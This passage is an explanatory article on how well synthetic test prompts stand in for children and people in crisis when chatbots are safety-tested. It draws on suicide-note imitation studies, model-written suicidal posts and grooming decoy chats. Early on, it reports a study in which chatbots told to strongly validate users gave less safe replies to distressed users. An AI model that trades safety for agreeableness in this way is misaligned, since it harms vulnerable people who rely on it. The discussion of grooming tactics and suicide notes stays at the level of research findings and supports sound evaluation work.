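# Synthetic test prompts as stand-ins for vulnerable users: how well they match what children and people in crisis write

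## Ecological validity, and why some users cannot be recruited

Developers and outside researchers test how a chatbot treats people at risk by sending it messages and grading the replies. They seldom have real messages from children, people thinking of suicide or people losing touch with reality, so they use synthetic prompts, which are test messages that no real user wrote in the situation they depict. Adults write some of these by imagining what such a user would type, and language models generate others. The target population is the real users a safety claim is about. Ecological validity is the extent to which results on synthetic prompts hold for that population.

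*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) follows the usual procedure on a small scale. It tests whether telling a chatbot to be warmer makes it less safe. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 40 candidate messages for each of four areas of distress: academic and work stress, body image and eating disorders, loneliness, and substance use. One researcher removed near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, and the pair kept 20 messages per area. Six chatbots answered all 80 messages under three conditions: no standing instruction, an instruction to be supportive and friendly, and an instruction to validate the user's feelings strongly. A judge, a language model that scores a chatbot's responses against written criteria, gave each of the 1,440 replies 0 to 2 points on each of four safety criteria and two criteria of care. The average safety score fell from about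 1.44 with no instruction to about 1.04 with the strongly validating one.

The drop is a more reliable guide to real distressed users than the 1.44. The same 80 messages were used under all three instructions, so differences between messages cannot explain the drop, though it might be larger or smaller among users who do not ask for approval. The 1.44 is an average over messages that Gemini wrote to a specification. Each had to describe a clearly unhealthy behaviour, ask for something a safe assistant should not simply agree to, and give enough context that nobody could take the behaviour for normal. A student who asks for help with an essay and mentions in passing not having eaten since Tuesday falls outside that specification. Nobody compared the 80 messages with real ones, and one author judged their realism by eye. Lalwani and Salam list the synthetic queries, the single-turn format and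 the "non crisis" topics among their study's limitations.

### What the term means

Ecological validity now means how far a result obtained under test conditions holds in the real setting it is meant to describe. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term in the mid-twentieth century, used it more narrowly. People rarely perceive the facts that matter to them directly, so they infer them from cues. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer judging a stranger's age. Grey hair, say, is a cue, and its ecological validity is the correlation between grey hair and age across the people the observer actually meets. How heavily the observer relies on the cue is a separate correlation, which Brunswik called cue utilization.

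The old meaning is useful for chatbots because a chatbot has to infer a hidden fact (the state of the person typing) from cues (the words). Suppose that every dangerous message in a test set mentions suicide outright, while many real ones do not. The explicit words are then a better cue inside the test than outside it, and a chatbot that reacts only to them will pass. Medicine has the same problem. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, give the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely signals a heart attack at 85 and a panic attack at 20. If a test writer varies age and symptoms independently, the test cases no longer reflect this link.

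Kihlstrom, in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* (2021), credits the psychologist Martin Orne with the modern sense of the term. He accepts both the original and modern senses because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, find the popular concept ill-formed and object that researchers use it to dismiss experiments without naming the setting they have in mind. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) argues in response that ideas may legitimately change their meaning, though it also objects to the use of the term as a "cudgel". Holleman and colleagues' advice to specify the context of interest is worth taking either way. For example, a study could specify fourteen-year-olds who write to a companion app late at night, rather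 than just "distressed users".

Brunswik used a separate term, "representative design", for the method that would make results generalize. The researcher specifies the conditions to which the findings should apply, then samples situations from those conditions, much as a pollster samples people. *Keep it real* recounts that he accused his colleagues of a double standard because they sampled their subjects with a population in mind but picked their stimuli by hand.

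Kopka and colleagues applied the method to health advice. Earlier tests of symptom-checking apps had relied on 45 cases that clinicians wrote in clinical language. Kopka and colleagues instead collected 14 days of posts from a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to physicians. They drew posts at random, discarding unsuitable ones, such as those whose writer had already seen a doctor, until they had 45 cases that filled quotas matching the mix of symptoms people enter into such apps. They kept the original wording except for small corrections, such as to typing errors and units. Laypeople, apps and language models then judged how urgent each case was. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 to 2 times as high on the real posts as on the clinicians' cases, and the odds of a safe answer were 1.8 to 3.4 times as high. The rankings of the best apps and the best models also changed.

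So an unrepresentative test set can make a system look worse than it is, not only better. However, the figures for laypeople and apps on the clinicians' cases came from earlier studies, and the two sets of cases differ in their illnesses as well as their wording, so nobody can say which difference explains the results. The changed rankings are still a problem for anyone who uses a fixed test set to choose between products.

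### Three properties that people confuse

People who call a test set "realistic" may mean that its messages look like real ones, that the mix of messages matches real use, or that its score accurately predicts performance in real use.

A message looks real if a reader who knows the target population would take it for genuine. Lalwani and Salam's review addressed this property, which applies to each message separately, so eighty convincing messages could still all be of the same kind.

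A test set can misrepresent real users even when each message in it looks genuine, because the mix of messages may be wrong. Distribution shift is any difference between how often each kind of message occurs in the test set and how often it occurs among real users. This difference can distort the failure rate, which is the share of messages to which the chatbot responds unsafely, under a stated definition of unsafe. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of messages that state a risk explicitly and on 20% of those that only hint at it. If 90% of test messages are explicit, the measured failure rate is 3.8%. If only 30% of real messages are explicit, the failure rate among users is 14.6%. Messages vary in disclosure level, which is how openly they state the risk, from explicit through indirect to coded. A test writer who needs the danger to be unmistakable will tend to set this level high. Even with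 the right proportions, the measured rate could still be wrong, because the hints in the test may be easier to read than the hints real people give.

In the 80-message test, Q was chosen for convenience, with 20 messages per area and instructions to cover a broad range of behaviours and tones. This breadth helps find failures but doesn't show how common they are.

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts what happens with real users. According to Holleman and colleagues, neuropsychologists often use "ecological validity" in this sense, to ask whether a clinical test predicts the trouble a patient will have with cooking or shopping. Establishing predictive validity requires outcomes to compare the scores with, so examining the prompts alone is not enough. A test can predict well without resembling the real task. An optician's letter chart doesn't look like anything people normally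 read, but it predicts fairly well who will struggle with road signs.

Even a prompt with authentic-looking wording can give a misleading score if the danger lies in facts about the user that the message leaves out. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model distil general questions about health and money from Reddit posts, and put them to three leading chatbots. A model judge rated the replies twice, once for a generic user and once given a particular person's profile. For highly vulnerable people, the same replies dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. In a follow-up, the researchers added up to five personal details to the questions, chosen either because users said they would disclose them or because professionals thought them relevant to safety. Neither choice closed the gap. The exact figures rest on a single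 judge that the researchers did not validate against human ratings, and the topics were not crises. But the result suggests that P should describe pairs of messages and people, so that a question about fasting from a healthy adult is a different test item from the same question sent by someone with an eating disorder.

### What stands in the way of sampling

The direct remedy would be to sample messages at random from the target population. For most products, testers can recruit users and ask them for messages, but there are several obstacles to doing this with children and people in crisis.

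The most formal barriers to recruiting vulnerable users apply to children. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets extra conditions for all research with children that it conducts or supports. An ethics committee must review the study, parents must generally give permission, and children who are capable of agreeing must actively do so; failing to object does not count. Some survey and interview studies that would be exempt from review with adults lose that exemption with children, according to HHS guidance. If a study carries more than minimal risk (roughly, more than daily life or a routine examination does) and offers the child no direct benefit, both parents must normally agree. These rules do not cover a company's privately funded tests, though other laws may.

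Requiring parental permission also distorts the sample. Testers want to hear from users like a thirteen-year-old who tells a chatbot what nobody at home knows, but asking the parents for permission could reveal the secret. An ethics committee may waive permission where requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the child, if the researchers provide another safeguard. Neglect and abuse are the standard examples.

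Consent is a concern in studies of suicidal adults because someone who wishes to die may not weigh the risks as others would. Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019), in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, think committees exaggerate this concern. Studies have found that psychiatric patients in general can consent, but those studies did not specify whether suicidal patients took part, and Nugent and colleagues want researchers to assess each person's capacity individually. Finding participants is also hard. Researchers usually have to recruit through emergency departments or psychiatric wards, whose patients may differ from other research samples in education, income and physical health. They probably also differ from people who type to a chatbot at home and never reach a hospital.

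A researcher who reads in real time that a participant intends to die tonight also has a duty to intervene. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, polled scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts about studies that follow participants by phone. About 94% said the research team should contact a high-risk participant directly, and the same share wanted a response within 24 hours of any sign of imminent risk. They split evenly on whether to call the emergency services.

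Such help is right, but it changes what people write. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants every time they report injuring themselves would defeat the purpose of the study and might discourage them from reporting. Someone who knows that a frank message brings a phone call may well send a less frank one. Practice varies. *SIMON*, a protocol for monitoring suicidal thoughts by phone, gives participants helpline details instead of responding in real time, partly because experts have no agreed way to determine a person's current risk and partly because the phones upload data only over Wi-Fi.

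Privacy limits even the reuse of old text, because people in distress name relatives, schools and diagnoses, and a sentence in a public post can be traced to its author with a search engine. Researchers also cannot promise suicidal participants complete confidentiality. Nugent and colleagues hold that a threat of imminent harm obliges researchers to break it.

### What remains possible

Some research with these users is still allowed. Researchers have studied existing chat logs with users' consent, and messages that young people had already sent and chose to donate. Old text has an ethical advantage over a live test because the study exposes nobody to a new reply. The HHS rules also exempt some observation of children's public behaviour, provided the investigators do not take part in it. A committee must decide whether an online forum counts as public. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers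 test certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk in real-world conditions, under a written plan.

Expert opinion has moved towards including vulnerable people in research. Of the 21 people who completed the final survey by Nock and colleagues, 19 said that researchers should not exclude anyone solely for being at high risk of suicide. The World Medical Association revised its code for medical research, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 2024. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) summarises the revision as acknowledging that excluding vulnerable people by default has left "enormous gaps" in medical knowledge.

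How much research with people at risk of suicide is off limits depends partly on whether raising the subject does harm. In a 2015 survey that Nugent and colleagues cite, 65% of ethics committee members feared that suicide research might make participants worse, but the pooled evidence is against this. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that exposure to questions or other material about suicide was associated with a small fall in suicidal thoughts, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and with lower odds of suicidal behaviour. The fall in suicidal thoughts was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. Another meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), covered 13 articles and found no significant harm.

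Fewer studies cover younger children. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes work by Laura Hennefield and colleagues, who screened 192 children aged 8 to 12 for a year, weekly if the child had a history of suicidal thoughts and monthly if not. More screening was not associated with more suicidal thoughts in either group. Among children without such a history, the odds of a positive answer rose by about 4% per survey week, just short of statistical significance, but only 1.6% of their screens were positive. Most of the children were white, and they came from earlier research on depression in preschoolers, so the result may not apply to other children.

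A study can find no harm on average even when a minority of participants react badly. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, questioned 82 people with current suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks. The daily ratings showed no worsening of mood. Looking back, however, 22% of participants said that their mood had suffered and 18% said that the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these effects. It is hard to separate the effects of a questionnaire from ordinary changes in mood in hindsight. Still, participants interviewed in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* were similarly divided. Some found that repeated surveys put their thoughts in perspective,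 while others reported more frequent or more intense thoughts. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of such phone-based studies, found no systematic harm but called its conclusions "tentative at best", because few studies had examined the question and most had no control group.

This evidence makes it hard to defend a blanket refusal to ask people in distress what they have written to a chatbot, or would write, if they consent and help is at hand. It does not justify having them use an untested chatbot, because the studies measured the effect of being asked questions, not of receiving an unsafe reply in a crisis.

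### The substitutes

Where testers cannot get real messages, or judge the effort too great, they fall back on one of these:

- Hand-written prompts, in which a researcher, a clinician or a hired adult writes what they suppose such a user would write. The clinicians' 45 medical cases belong here.
- Rewritten prompts, which start from an existing prompt or post and change its apparent author, for example by putting an adult's question into a child's voice. The wording may become childlike while the choice of subject remains an adult's.
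- Model-generated single messages, like the 80 queries of Lalwani and Salam. A tester can have thousands of them in an afternoon, and their variety depends on the template and on the habits of the model.
- Simulated users, meaning language models told to play a user over several turns of conversation. They can respond to what the chatbot has just said, which a fixed list of messages cannot. Even a genuine transcript stops fitting once a new chatbot answers differently from the old one.
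- Disguised real text, a rewritten prompt that keeps the original writer's situation and alters the words to hide who that writer was. It stays closest to the target population. But spelling, slang and odd particulars are what identify a person, and they may also be the cues from which a chatbot could have told that a child was typing.

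## Genuine and simulated suicide notes

The oldest direct comparison of crisis writing with an imitation of it is in *Clues to Suicide* (1957). The psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow published 33 notes by men who had died by suicide, and paired each with a note that a man who was not suicidal had written on request. The men who wrote on request worked in the same way as people who write test prompts by hand. Researchers have reanalysed the 66 notes many times to measure how the genuine and simulated ones differ and to see whether readers can tell them apart.

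### How Shneidman and Farberow made the pairs

The genuine notes came from the Los Angeles County coroner's office. Shneidman and Farberow drew them at random from notes written between 1945 and 1953, according to *Determining the Authenticity of Suicide Notes* (Bennell, Jones and Taylor, 2011). For the simulated notes, volunteers wrote what they would leave if they were going to take their own lives. Shneidman and Farberow paired each genuine note with a simulated one, matching the writers for age and occupational level. All the writers were white, Protestant, male US citizens aged 25 to 59.

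Without matching, differences in age or education between the men who died and the volunteers could account for differences in sentence length or vocabulary. Matching does not equalise the writers' circumstances, though. A man who was about to die was writing about his actual family and debts, while a volunteer had to imagine what he would say about his own. Anyone who imitates a person in crisis has to do the same, so this difference belongs in the comparison.

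The screening of volunteers is a bigger problem, because it removed the people most likely to know the state the notes were meant to imitate. Shneidman asked anyone he suspected of a personality disorder or a tendency to morbid thoughts to write about the happiest day of their life instead, then discarded the result. A tester who hires writers with past experience of suicidal thoughts might get more realistic writing than these volunteers produced.

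### What differed

Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues (2010), in *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, counted features of the wording by computer. Some of the clearest differences were these:

| Average per note | Genuine | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 109 | 66 |
| Sentences | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Past-tense verbs | 4.8 | 1.2 |
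| Numbers | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The genuine notes were about 1.6 times as long as the simulated ones, but they had four times as many past-tense verbs and six times as many numbers, so length alone does not explain these differences. Men who were about to die wrote more about things that had happened and gave more particulars. They also used shorter sentences and simpler language. These are averages, and individual notes varied widely. The standard deviation of length among the genuine notes was 98 words, nearly as large as the average, so many were as short as the simulated notes.

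*Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes* (Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues, 2008), an earlier analysis of the same notes, found more than twice as many nouns in the genuine notes as in the simulated ones. Of the men who died, 20% gave away possessions in their notes, while no imitator did.

Genuine notes also give instructions to survivors more often than simulated ones do. In *Genuine and Simulated Suicide Notes* (2014), Ioannou and Debowska sorted the content of the notes into 74 categories and found instructions in 45% of the genuine ones. Their test statistic implies about 21% for the simulated ones. Shneidman and Farberow had earlier suggested that a man who has accepted that he will soon be gone thinks about the practical matters he will leave behind, while an imitator does not carry his fantasy far enough to consider them.

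The imitators wrote more about suicide as a subject. Ioannou and Debowska describe an early content analysis in which imitations contained more abstractions, such as "life" and "fate", more verbs of thinking and more references to the act of suicide. If people who write test prompts have the same habit, their prompts will disclose more than real messages do.

The imitations resembled genuine notes in some ways. Apologies appeared in 48% of genuine notes and 42% of imitations, and expressions of love in 45% and 36%. Medical and psychiatric problems came up equally often in both. Ioannou and Debowska conclude that apology, love and praise of a partner form a core that anyone can reproduce.

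The studies disagree about the emotions in the notes. Several found more positive feeling in genuine notes, which seems to conflict with the small gap in expressions of love. This is partly because of what the coders counted. Ioannou and Debowska had a separate category for love expressed at some length, which was significantly more common in genuine notes. So the imitators knew that a note should mention love, but they wrote less about it.

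The evidence on anger is less clear. Earlier studies, at least one of them on the same 66 notes, found more anger in the simulated notes, while Ioannou and Debowska found more in the genuine ones. Where the notes were the same, the disagreement must come from how researchers defined and coded anger, and perhaps partly from chance. Ioannou and Debowska report twelve statistically significant differences among their 74 categories, and chance alone could produce three or four.

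### Whether readers could tell

In their 2008 experiment, Pestian and colleagues gave the notes to five mental health professionals, who judged each one genuine or simulated. The professionals were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The best of several machine-learning algorithms was right 78% of the time, which was not significantly better than the professionals. The algorithm did best with word counts, parts of speech and readability. It did worse when the researchers added the emotions expressed in the notes, although the professionals had relied mainly on those.

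The 2010 experiment was larger, with 11 professionals and 31 psychiatric trainees. Pestian and colleagues report different figures in their abstract and their results table. In the abstract, the trainees were right 49% of the time, the professionals 63% and the best algorithm 78%. In the table, the figures are 51%, 61% and 74%. In both sets, the trainees did about as well as chance, and the professionals were wrong about more than a third of the notes.

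The algorithm's score probably overstates how well it performs, because the researchers tried ten algorithms on the same small collection and this one scored highest. The features that the algorithms used most often also included the pseudonyms "Betty", "Jones" and "Smith", which Pestian and colleagues kept as a sign that the writer had named somebody. An algorithm that uses "Betty" to classify notes may be partly detecting how an editor anonymised them.

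A simpler approach gives a more cautious estimate. In 2007 Jones and Bennell, in *The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules*, reported an accuracy of .82 for a statistical rule. This figure is probably an area under the curve (AUC), which is what their type of analysis usually reports. If so, given one genuine note and one imitation picked at random, the rule would identify the genuine one 82% of the time. An AUC of .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other researchers have quoted the figure as 82% of notes classified correctly, which is a different measure.

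That rule was fitted to the whole collection. Bennell and colleagues later fitted a new one to 46 of the notes and tried it on the other 20. It used only two features:

score = 0.57 − 0.10 × (average words per sentence) + 0.29 × (number of positive expressions)

A higher score means a note is more likely to be genuine, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability. A note with eight words per sentence and three positive expressions scores 0.64, which gives it about a 65% chance of being genuine. With fourteen words per sentence and one positive expression, the chance is about 37%. The probability for an ordinary note is therefore never close to 0% or 100%, but the rule's AUC on the 20 unseen notes was .73. This figure is rough because there were only ten notes of each kind.

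Untrained students did much worse on the same 20 notes, with AUCs of .49 in one study and .45 in another. In the first study, telling students about the two useful features made no difference. In the second, the researchers told students to use only those features, and a group that also received worked examples and feedback reached .64. Another group also received exact cut-offs, such as treating an average of 11 or more words per sentence as a sign of imitation, but reached only .55 because the cut-offs taken from the 46 notes did not suit the other 20. Bennell and colleagues also cite a study in which police officers judged 30 notes and performed at chance.

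The students' beliefs help explain why they failed. In a survey of the untrained group in the second study, 88% said that genuine notes typically give a reason for the suicide, but earlier research had found this feature of little use for telling genuine notes from simulated ones. The imitators, also lay people, presumably held similar beliefs, so they would have written notes that matched what the students expected and therefore seemed genuine to them.

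The trainees could not tell the imitations from the genuine notes, even though the two differed in length, grammar and content. An expert's judgment that a synthetic prompt is realistic is therefore weak evidence that it matches what real users write. Expert review can still catch obviously wrong prompts, and the professionals' accuracy of 61% to 71% suggests that clinical experience helps somewhat.

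Some measured differences, such as a sentence having fourteen words instead of twelve, are unlikely to make a chatbot less safe. Giving away possessions matters more because clinicians treat it as a warning sign. A tester who used only imitations like these would not find out whether a chatbot recognizes it.

Developers of synthetic text still use expert ratings. *SynSym* (2026) describes a method for generating short statements of depressive symptoms, which two psychiatrists rated for clinical validity. Their average ratings were 4.99 and 5.00. These ratings are good evidence that the statements express the intended symptoms, but poor evidence that they match real posts, which vary in style. One collection that the researchers used to evaluate their method contains concise, clinical descriptions, while another contains more figurative and indirect language. A clinically valid statement could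 resemble only one of these collections, or neither.

### How far the notes generalise

All these analyses use the same 66 notes, so any quirk of the original collection would affect all of them, and their agreement is not independent replication. In 2010 Pestian and colleagues called the sample small but knew of no other suitable for this kind of research. The notes don't show how genuine notes by women, teenagers or people outside the United States differ from simulated ones.

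*Revealing semantic and emotional structure of suicide notes with cognitive network science* uses a newer, larger collection of 139 genuine notes from 1958 to 2016, gathered from newspapers, books and earlier studies. The notes average about 120 words, close to the length of the older genuine notes, although the compilers had discarded the shortest ones. The collection has no matched imitations, so it can't be used to check whether the other differences between genuine and simulated notes recur.

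A suicide note also differs from a chat message. Its writer is addressing people who will read it after the writer's death, and doesn't expect an answer. Someone who types to a chatbot may be undecided about suicide, may want to be talked out of it, or may be asking about something else, so there is no reason to expect the message to include instructions to survivors. Test designers should therefore not use the specific differences between genuine and simulated notes as a checklist for prompts. They are more likely to be able to apply the general finding that people who imagine a crisis reproduce its familiar themes but miss details that come from living through it.

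Finally, the imitators were lay people who each wrote one note. A language model might avoid a layperson's mistakes, because its training text probably includes many real accounts of suicidal thoughts. Testing this requires comparing model-written text with real text.

### Posts written by a model

In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write suicidal and non-suicidal posts because they wanted more varied material for training software that detects suicidal posts. They compared the generated posts with three collections of real Reddit posts.

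On average, the synthetic posts were similar to the real ones in readability and richness of vocabulary, with no statistically significant differences. Their mean readability score was 75.8, against 75.8 to 82.5 in the real collections. These averages are hard to interpret because the researchers had joined each user's posts into a single text in one real collection, and longer texts repeat more words, which makes their vocabulary look poorer.

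The researchers measured each text's entropy, which is higher when its words or characters are more varied and less predictable. Average entropy was about the same in every collection, but the standard deviation was 0.05 among synthetic posts and between 0.17 and 0.75 among real ones. Entropy therefore varied at least three times as much among real posts, a difference that a reviewer reading one post at a time could not notice.

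Ghanadian and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that labels posts as suicidal or not. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the program misses suicidal posts or raises false alarms. The program scored lower on the kind of post it had not been trained on. After training on real posts, it scored 0.87 on other real posts but 0.70 on synthetic ones. After training on synthetic posts, it scored 0.86 on synthetic posts and 0.81 on real ones.

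Not all of the gap comes from the way GPT-3.5 writes, because the real and synthetic posts also differed in subject and labelling. To broaden the subjects, the researchers had the model write about 23 risk factors from the psychological literature, including dementia, immigration and racism. They found that the real posts were mostly about depression, anxiety and family trouble, and that many of the other factors hardly appeared. The labels also meant different things. In the real collection used for training, "non-suicidal" included users whom annotators had judged to be at low risk. The model labelled the synthetic posts itself, and two experts agreed with its labels 90% of the time.

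The broad coverage had a practical benefit, since a classifier trained on a mixture of real and synthetic posts scored 0.91 on real posts and 0.90 on synthetic ones. Synthetic text can therefore usefully supplement real posts even when it imitates them poorly. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may write more varied posts, particularly if they are given a different person to imitate each time.

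In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took this approach with a newer model and whole conversations. They drew 240 profiles from a US health survey, split equally among people in low, moderate and serious distress, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with a chatbot. With advice from a psychotherapist, they told the model to write casually and briefly, and to keep personal details private by default. Overall, the simulated users disclosed roughly as much about themselves as clients did in real counselling transcripts.

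The match is encouraging because the simulated clients could easily have disclosed too much. But the conversations were about mental health in general, and the real clients were talking to human counsellors. People may tell a chatbot more or less than they would tell a counsellor. Two sets of conversations can also contain the same amount of disclosure but differ in what people disclose and how openly.

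## Adults posing as children in online chats

Imitating a person in a conversation can misrepresent that person, as imitating a suicide note can, but it also influences what the other person writes. This has happened in research on online grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse the child sexually. For years, much of that research and most software for detecting grooming relied on chats in which adult volunteers pretended to be children. Several teams have since compared these chats with those of real children.

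### Why researchers used decoys

The volunteers, or decoys, worked for an American non-profit group called Perverted Justice. *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers* (Kinzel, 2021) recounts that from 2004 to 2019 they posed as children in chat rooms and worked with the police to catch groomers. When a case led to a conviction, the group put the transcript on its website, and the archive grew to 622 chats.

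Chats with real victims are evidence in criminal cases, so researchers usually have to get them from the police, who attach strict conditions. *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk* (Evans and Lorenzo-Dus, 2025) examines 75 such chats from UK police. The researchers' agreement forbids them to give detailed demographics, and they cannot deposit the chats for others to check. By contrast, anyone could download the Perverted Justice archive. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) calls the lack of real data a major bottleneck and the archive the only public source its authors knew of.

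Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, reviewed 32 articles on grooming published since 2000. Sixteen used cases with real victims, ten used cases with volunteer decoys, one used police officers posing as children, and five used a mixture. Developers of detection software had less choice because they need transcripts to train it on. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) wrote that detection methods still relied mainly on decoy chats.

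### Coercion in real and decoy chats

The linguists Emily Chiang and Tim Grant studied both kinds of chat. In *Online grooming* (2017), they sorted the offenders' messages in seven Perverted Justice transcripts into 14 purposes, or "moves", such as building rapport or judging the risk of being caught. They acknowledged that decoys might not behave like children, but reasoned that the tactics were authentic because the offenders were real.

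In *Deceptive Identity Performance*, Chiang and Grant (2018) then applied the method to chats with real victims. A UK police force gave them about 2,500 chat logs of one convicted man. They drew 20 at random from those longer than 100 lines, each with a different victim. The man openly pressured his victims in more than half of the 20 chats and blackmailed them in a smaller number. Chiang and Grant had not found either move in the decoy chats, and they think the most likely reason is that he had to deal with real distrust and rejection.

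One man cannot represent all offenders, and Chiang and Grant also chose the two samples differently. For the 2017 study, they left out transcripts in which the offender tried to start sexual interaction immediately. The man in the 2018 study often did so within the first few lines, so the 2017 rule would have excluded many of his chats.

Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion and Sexual Extortion?*, avoided the selection problem by searching all 622 decoy chats. They found that overtly persuasive language was rare, and they found no extortion. A search for particular wording can miss pressure phrased in unexpected ways, so the finding on persuasion is less certain than the one on extortion. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus cite other research on offenders who threatened real children, so the man in the 2018 study was not unique.

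### Decoys, police officers and real victims

Ringenberg and colleagues compared 60 chats between convicted offenders and three groups: 20 Perverted Justice decoys, 20 police officers posing as minors, and 20 underage victims. American police agencies supplied the officers' and victims' chats. An expert and an undergraduate looked for 14 grooming tactics. They agreed on more than 80% of their labels in a trial of six chats, and the expert then labelled most of the rest alone.

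Six of the 14 tactics differed significantly between the groups. For four of them, the table gives the share of chats in which each appeared, along with the average chat length.

| | Decoys | Police officers | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 1,425 | 257 | 523 |
| Age difference acknowledged | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Sexual history discussed | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Offender tested what the other person would agree to | 85% | 25% | 55% |
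| Phone calls discussed | 75% | 25% | 55% |

Length may explain some of these gaps. The decoy chats were 2.7 times as long as the victims' chats, so any given tactic had more chances to occur at least once. But length cannot explain how often the age difference came up. The officers' chats were only half as long as the victims', partly because the police transcripts were often incomplete, yet the age difference came up in 90% of them.

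Ringenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Officers raised the subject of age to get the offender to acknowledge that the contact was illegal. Real victims had also often known the offender beforehand, so both sides were aware of the age gap and did not discuss it. The second explanation reflects a difference in the kinds of cases covered, rather than in how well the adults imitated children, because the stings involved only strangers.

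The two groups of adults also differed, although both were posing as children to gather evidence. Officers tended to answer direct questions vaguely, and Ringenberg and colleagues suggest that offenders changed tactics as a result. A check on one group of imitators is therefore weak evidence about another group with different training.

Coercion did not differ significantly between the three groups, which seems to contradict Chiang and Grant. However, the two teams defined coercion differently, and groups of 20 are large enough to reveal only large differences. For example, a standard test would not have found a significant difference if two of the decoy chats and seven of the victims' chats had contained coercion. The absence of blackmail from 622 decoy chats is therefore the firmer result. It remains unclear how much decoy chats and victims' chats differ in milder forms of pressure.

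### How a decoy changes the other side of the conversation

Decoys worked under rules that no child follows. They could not make the first contact, suggest a meeting or begin a sexual conversation, according to Ringenberg's thesis, *The DVL in the Details* (2021). A member of Perverted Justice likewise told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that the group never started private conversations. Unlike children, decoys were also trying to collect evidence, which gave them a reason to respond positively to remarks that would normally seem awkward or inappropriate.

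Both the rules and the goal affected what offenders wrote. Offenders often hint at what they want. Ringenberg and colleagues found that decoys and officers responded to hints by repeatedly asking what the offender meant, which the researchers did not see real victims do. An offender who answers states his intention more openly than he would have to a child, so the decoy's questions raise the level of disclosure in both his messages and the conversation as a whole.

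Real victims also ended uncomfortable exchanges sooner and in firmer words than decoys and officers, who made excuses that put the offender off without ending the contact. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus found that resistance is a large part of how real children talk to groomers. Among pairs of words that often occurred together in the children's messages, 24% of those about relations between the speakers expressed resistance. In *Online paedophile tactics exposed in forensic linguistic study* (2018), an article from Aston University, Chiang says that some victims' resistance provoked more coercion from the offender, and suggests that decoys may not have prompted extortion. Blackmail also requires the offender to have something compromising, and the victims Ringenberg and colleagues studied were more likely than decoys or officers to send pictures.

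Copying the topics of real chats would not be enough to make an adult's imitation of a child realistic. In *Are You a Cop?*, Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024) compared 20 chats between offenders and officers posing as minors with 20 chats between offenders and victims. The kinds of topics and behaviour that made offenders suspicious of officers also occurred in the chats with real minors, but did not arouse suspicion there. The chats with real minors also contained explicit boundary-setting and deep relationships, which may have changed how offenders understood the same topics.

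Each message in a chat responds to the one before, so an error in how a decoy imitates a child affects the whole conversation. The offender's messages are genuine, but they are not a sample of what he would write to a child. Replacing the decoy's lines with a real child's would not fix the transcript, because the offender's replies would still be answers to the decoy. Similarly, when a tester poses as a teenager, a chatbot's replies can differ from those it would give a real teenager.

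It is harder to say how much of the difference this mechanism causes. Earlier psychological research summarised by Ringenberg and colleagues suggests that stings catch a different type of offender. None of these comparisons includes the same offender chatting with both a decoy and a child, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the decoy from differences between the offenders.

### Whether decoys write like teenagers

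There is less evidence about the decoys' own wording. Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets*, a project summary, compares Perverted Justice chats with risky sexual conversations from messages that real teenagers donated. It reports a "big difference" between the decoys' language and the teenagers', but gives no figures and lists the publication as in preparation. The decoys wrote in chat rooms and the teenagers on Instagram, mostly in different years, so some of the difference may come from the platform and the period.

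The summary also reports that the decoys' language was very similar to the offenders'. This does not necessarily make the decoys poor imitations of children, because Evans and Lorenzo-Dus found that real children's talk also resembled groomers' talk. When they sorted common word pairs by topic and function, all but one of the categories appeared in both the children's and the groomers' language. People in the same conversation discuss the same things, and groomers may deliberately imitate a child's style.

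### What the decoy chats were still good for

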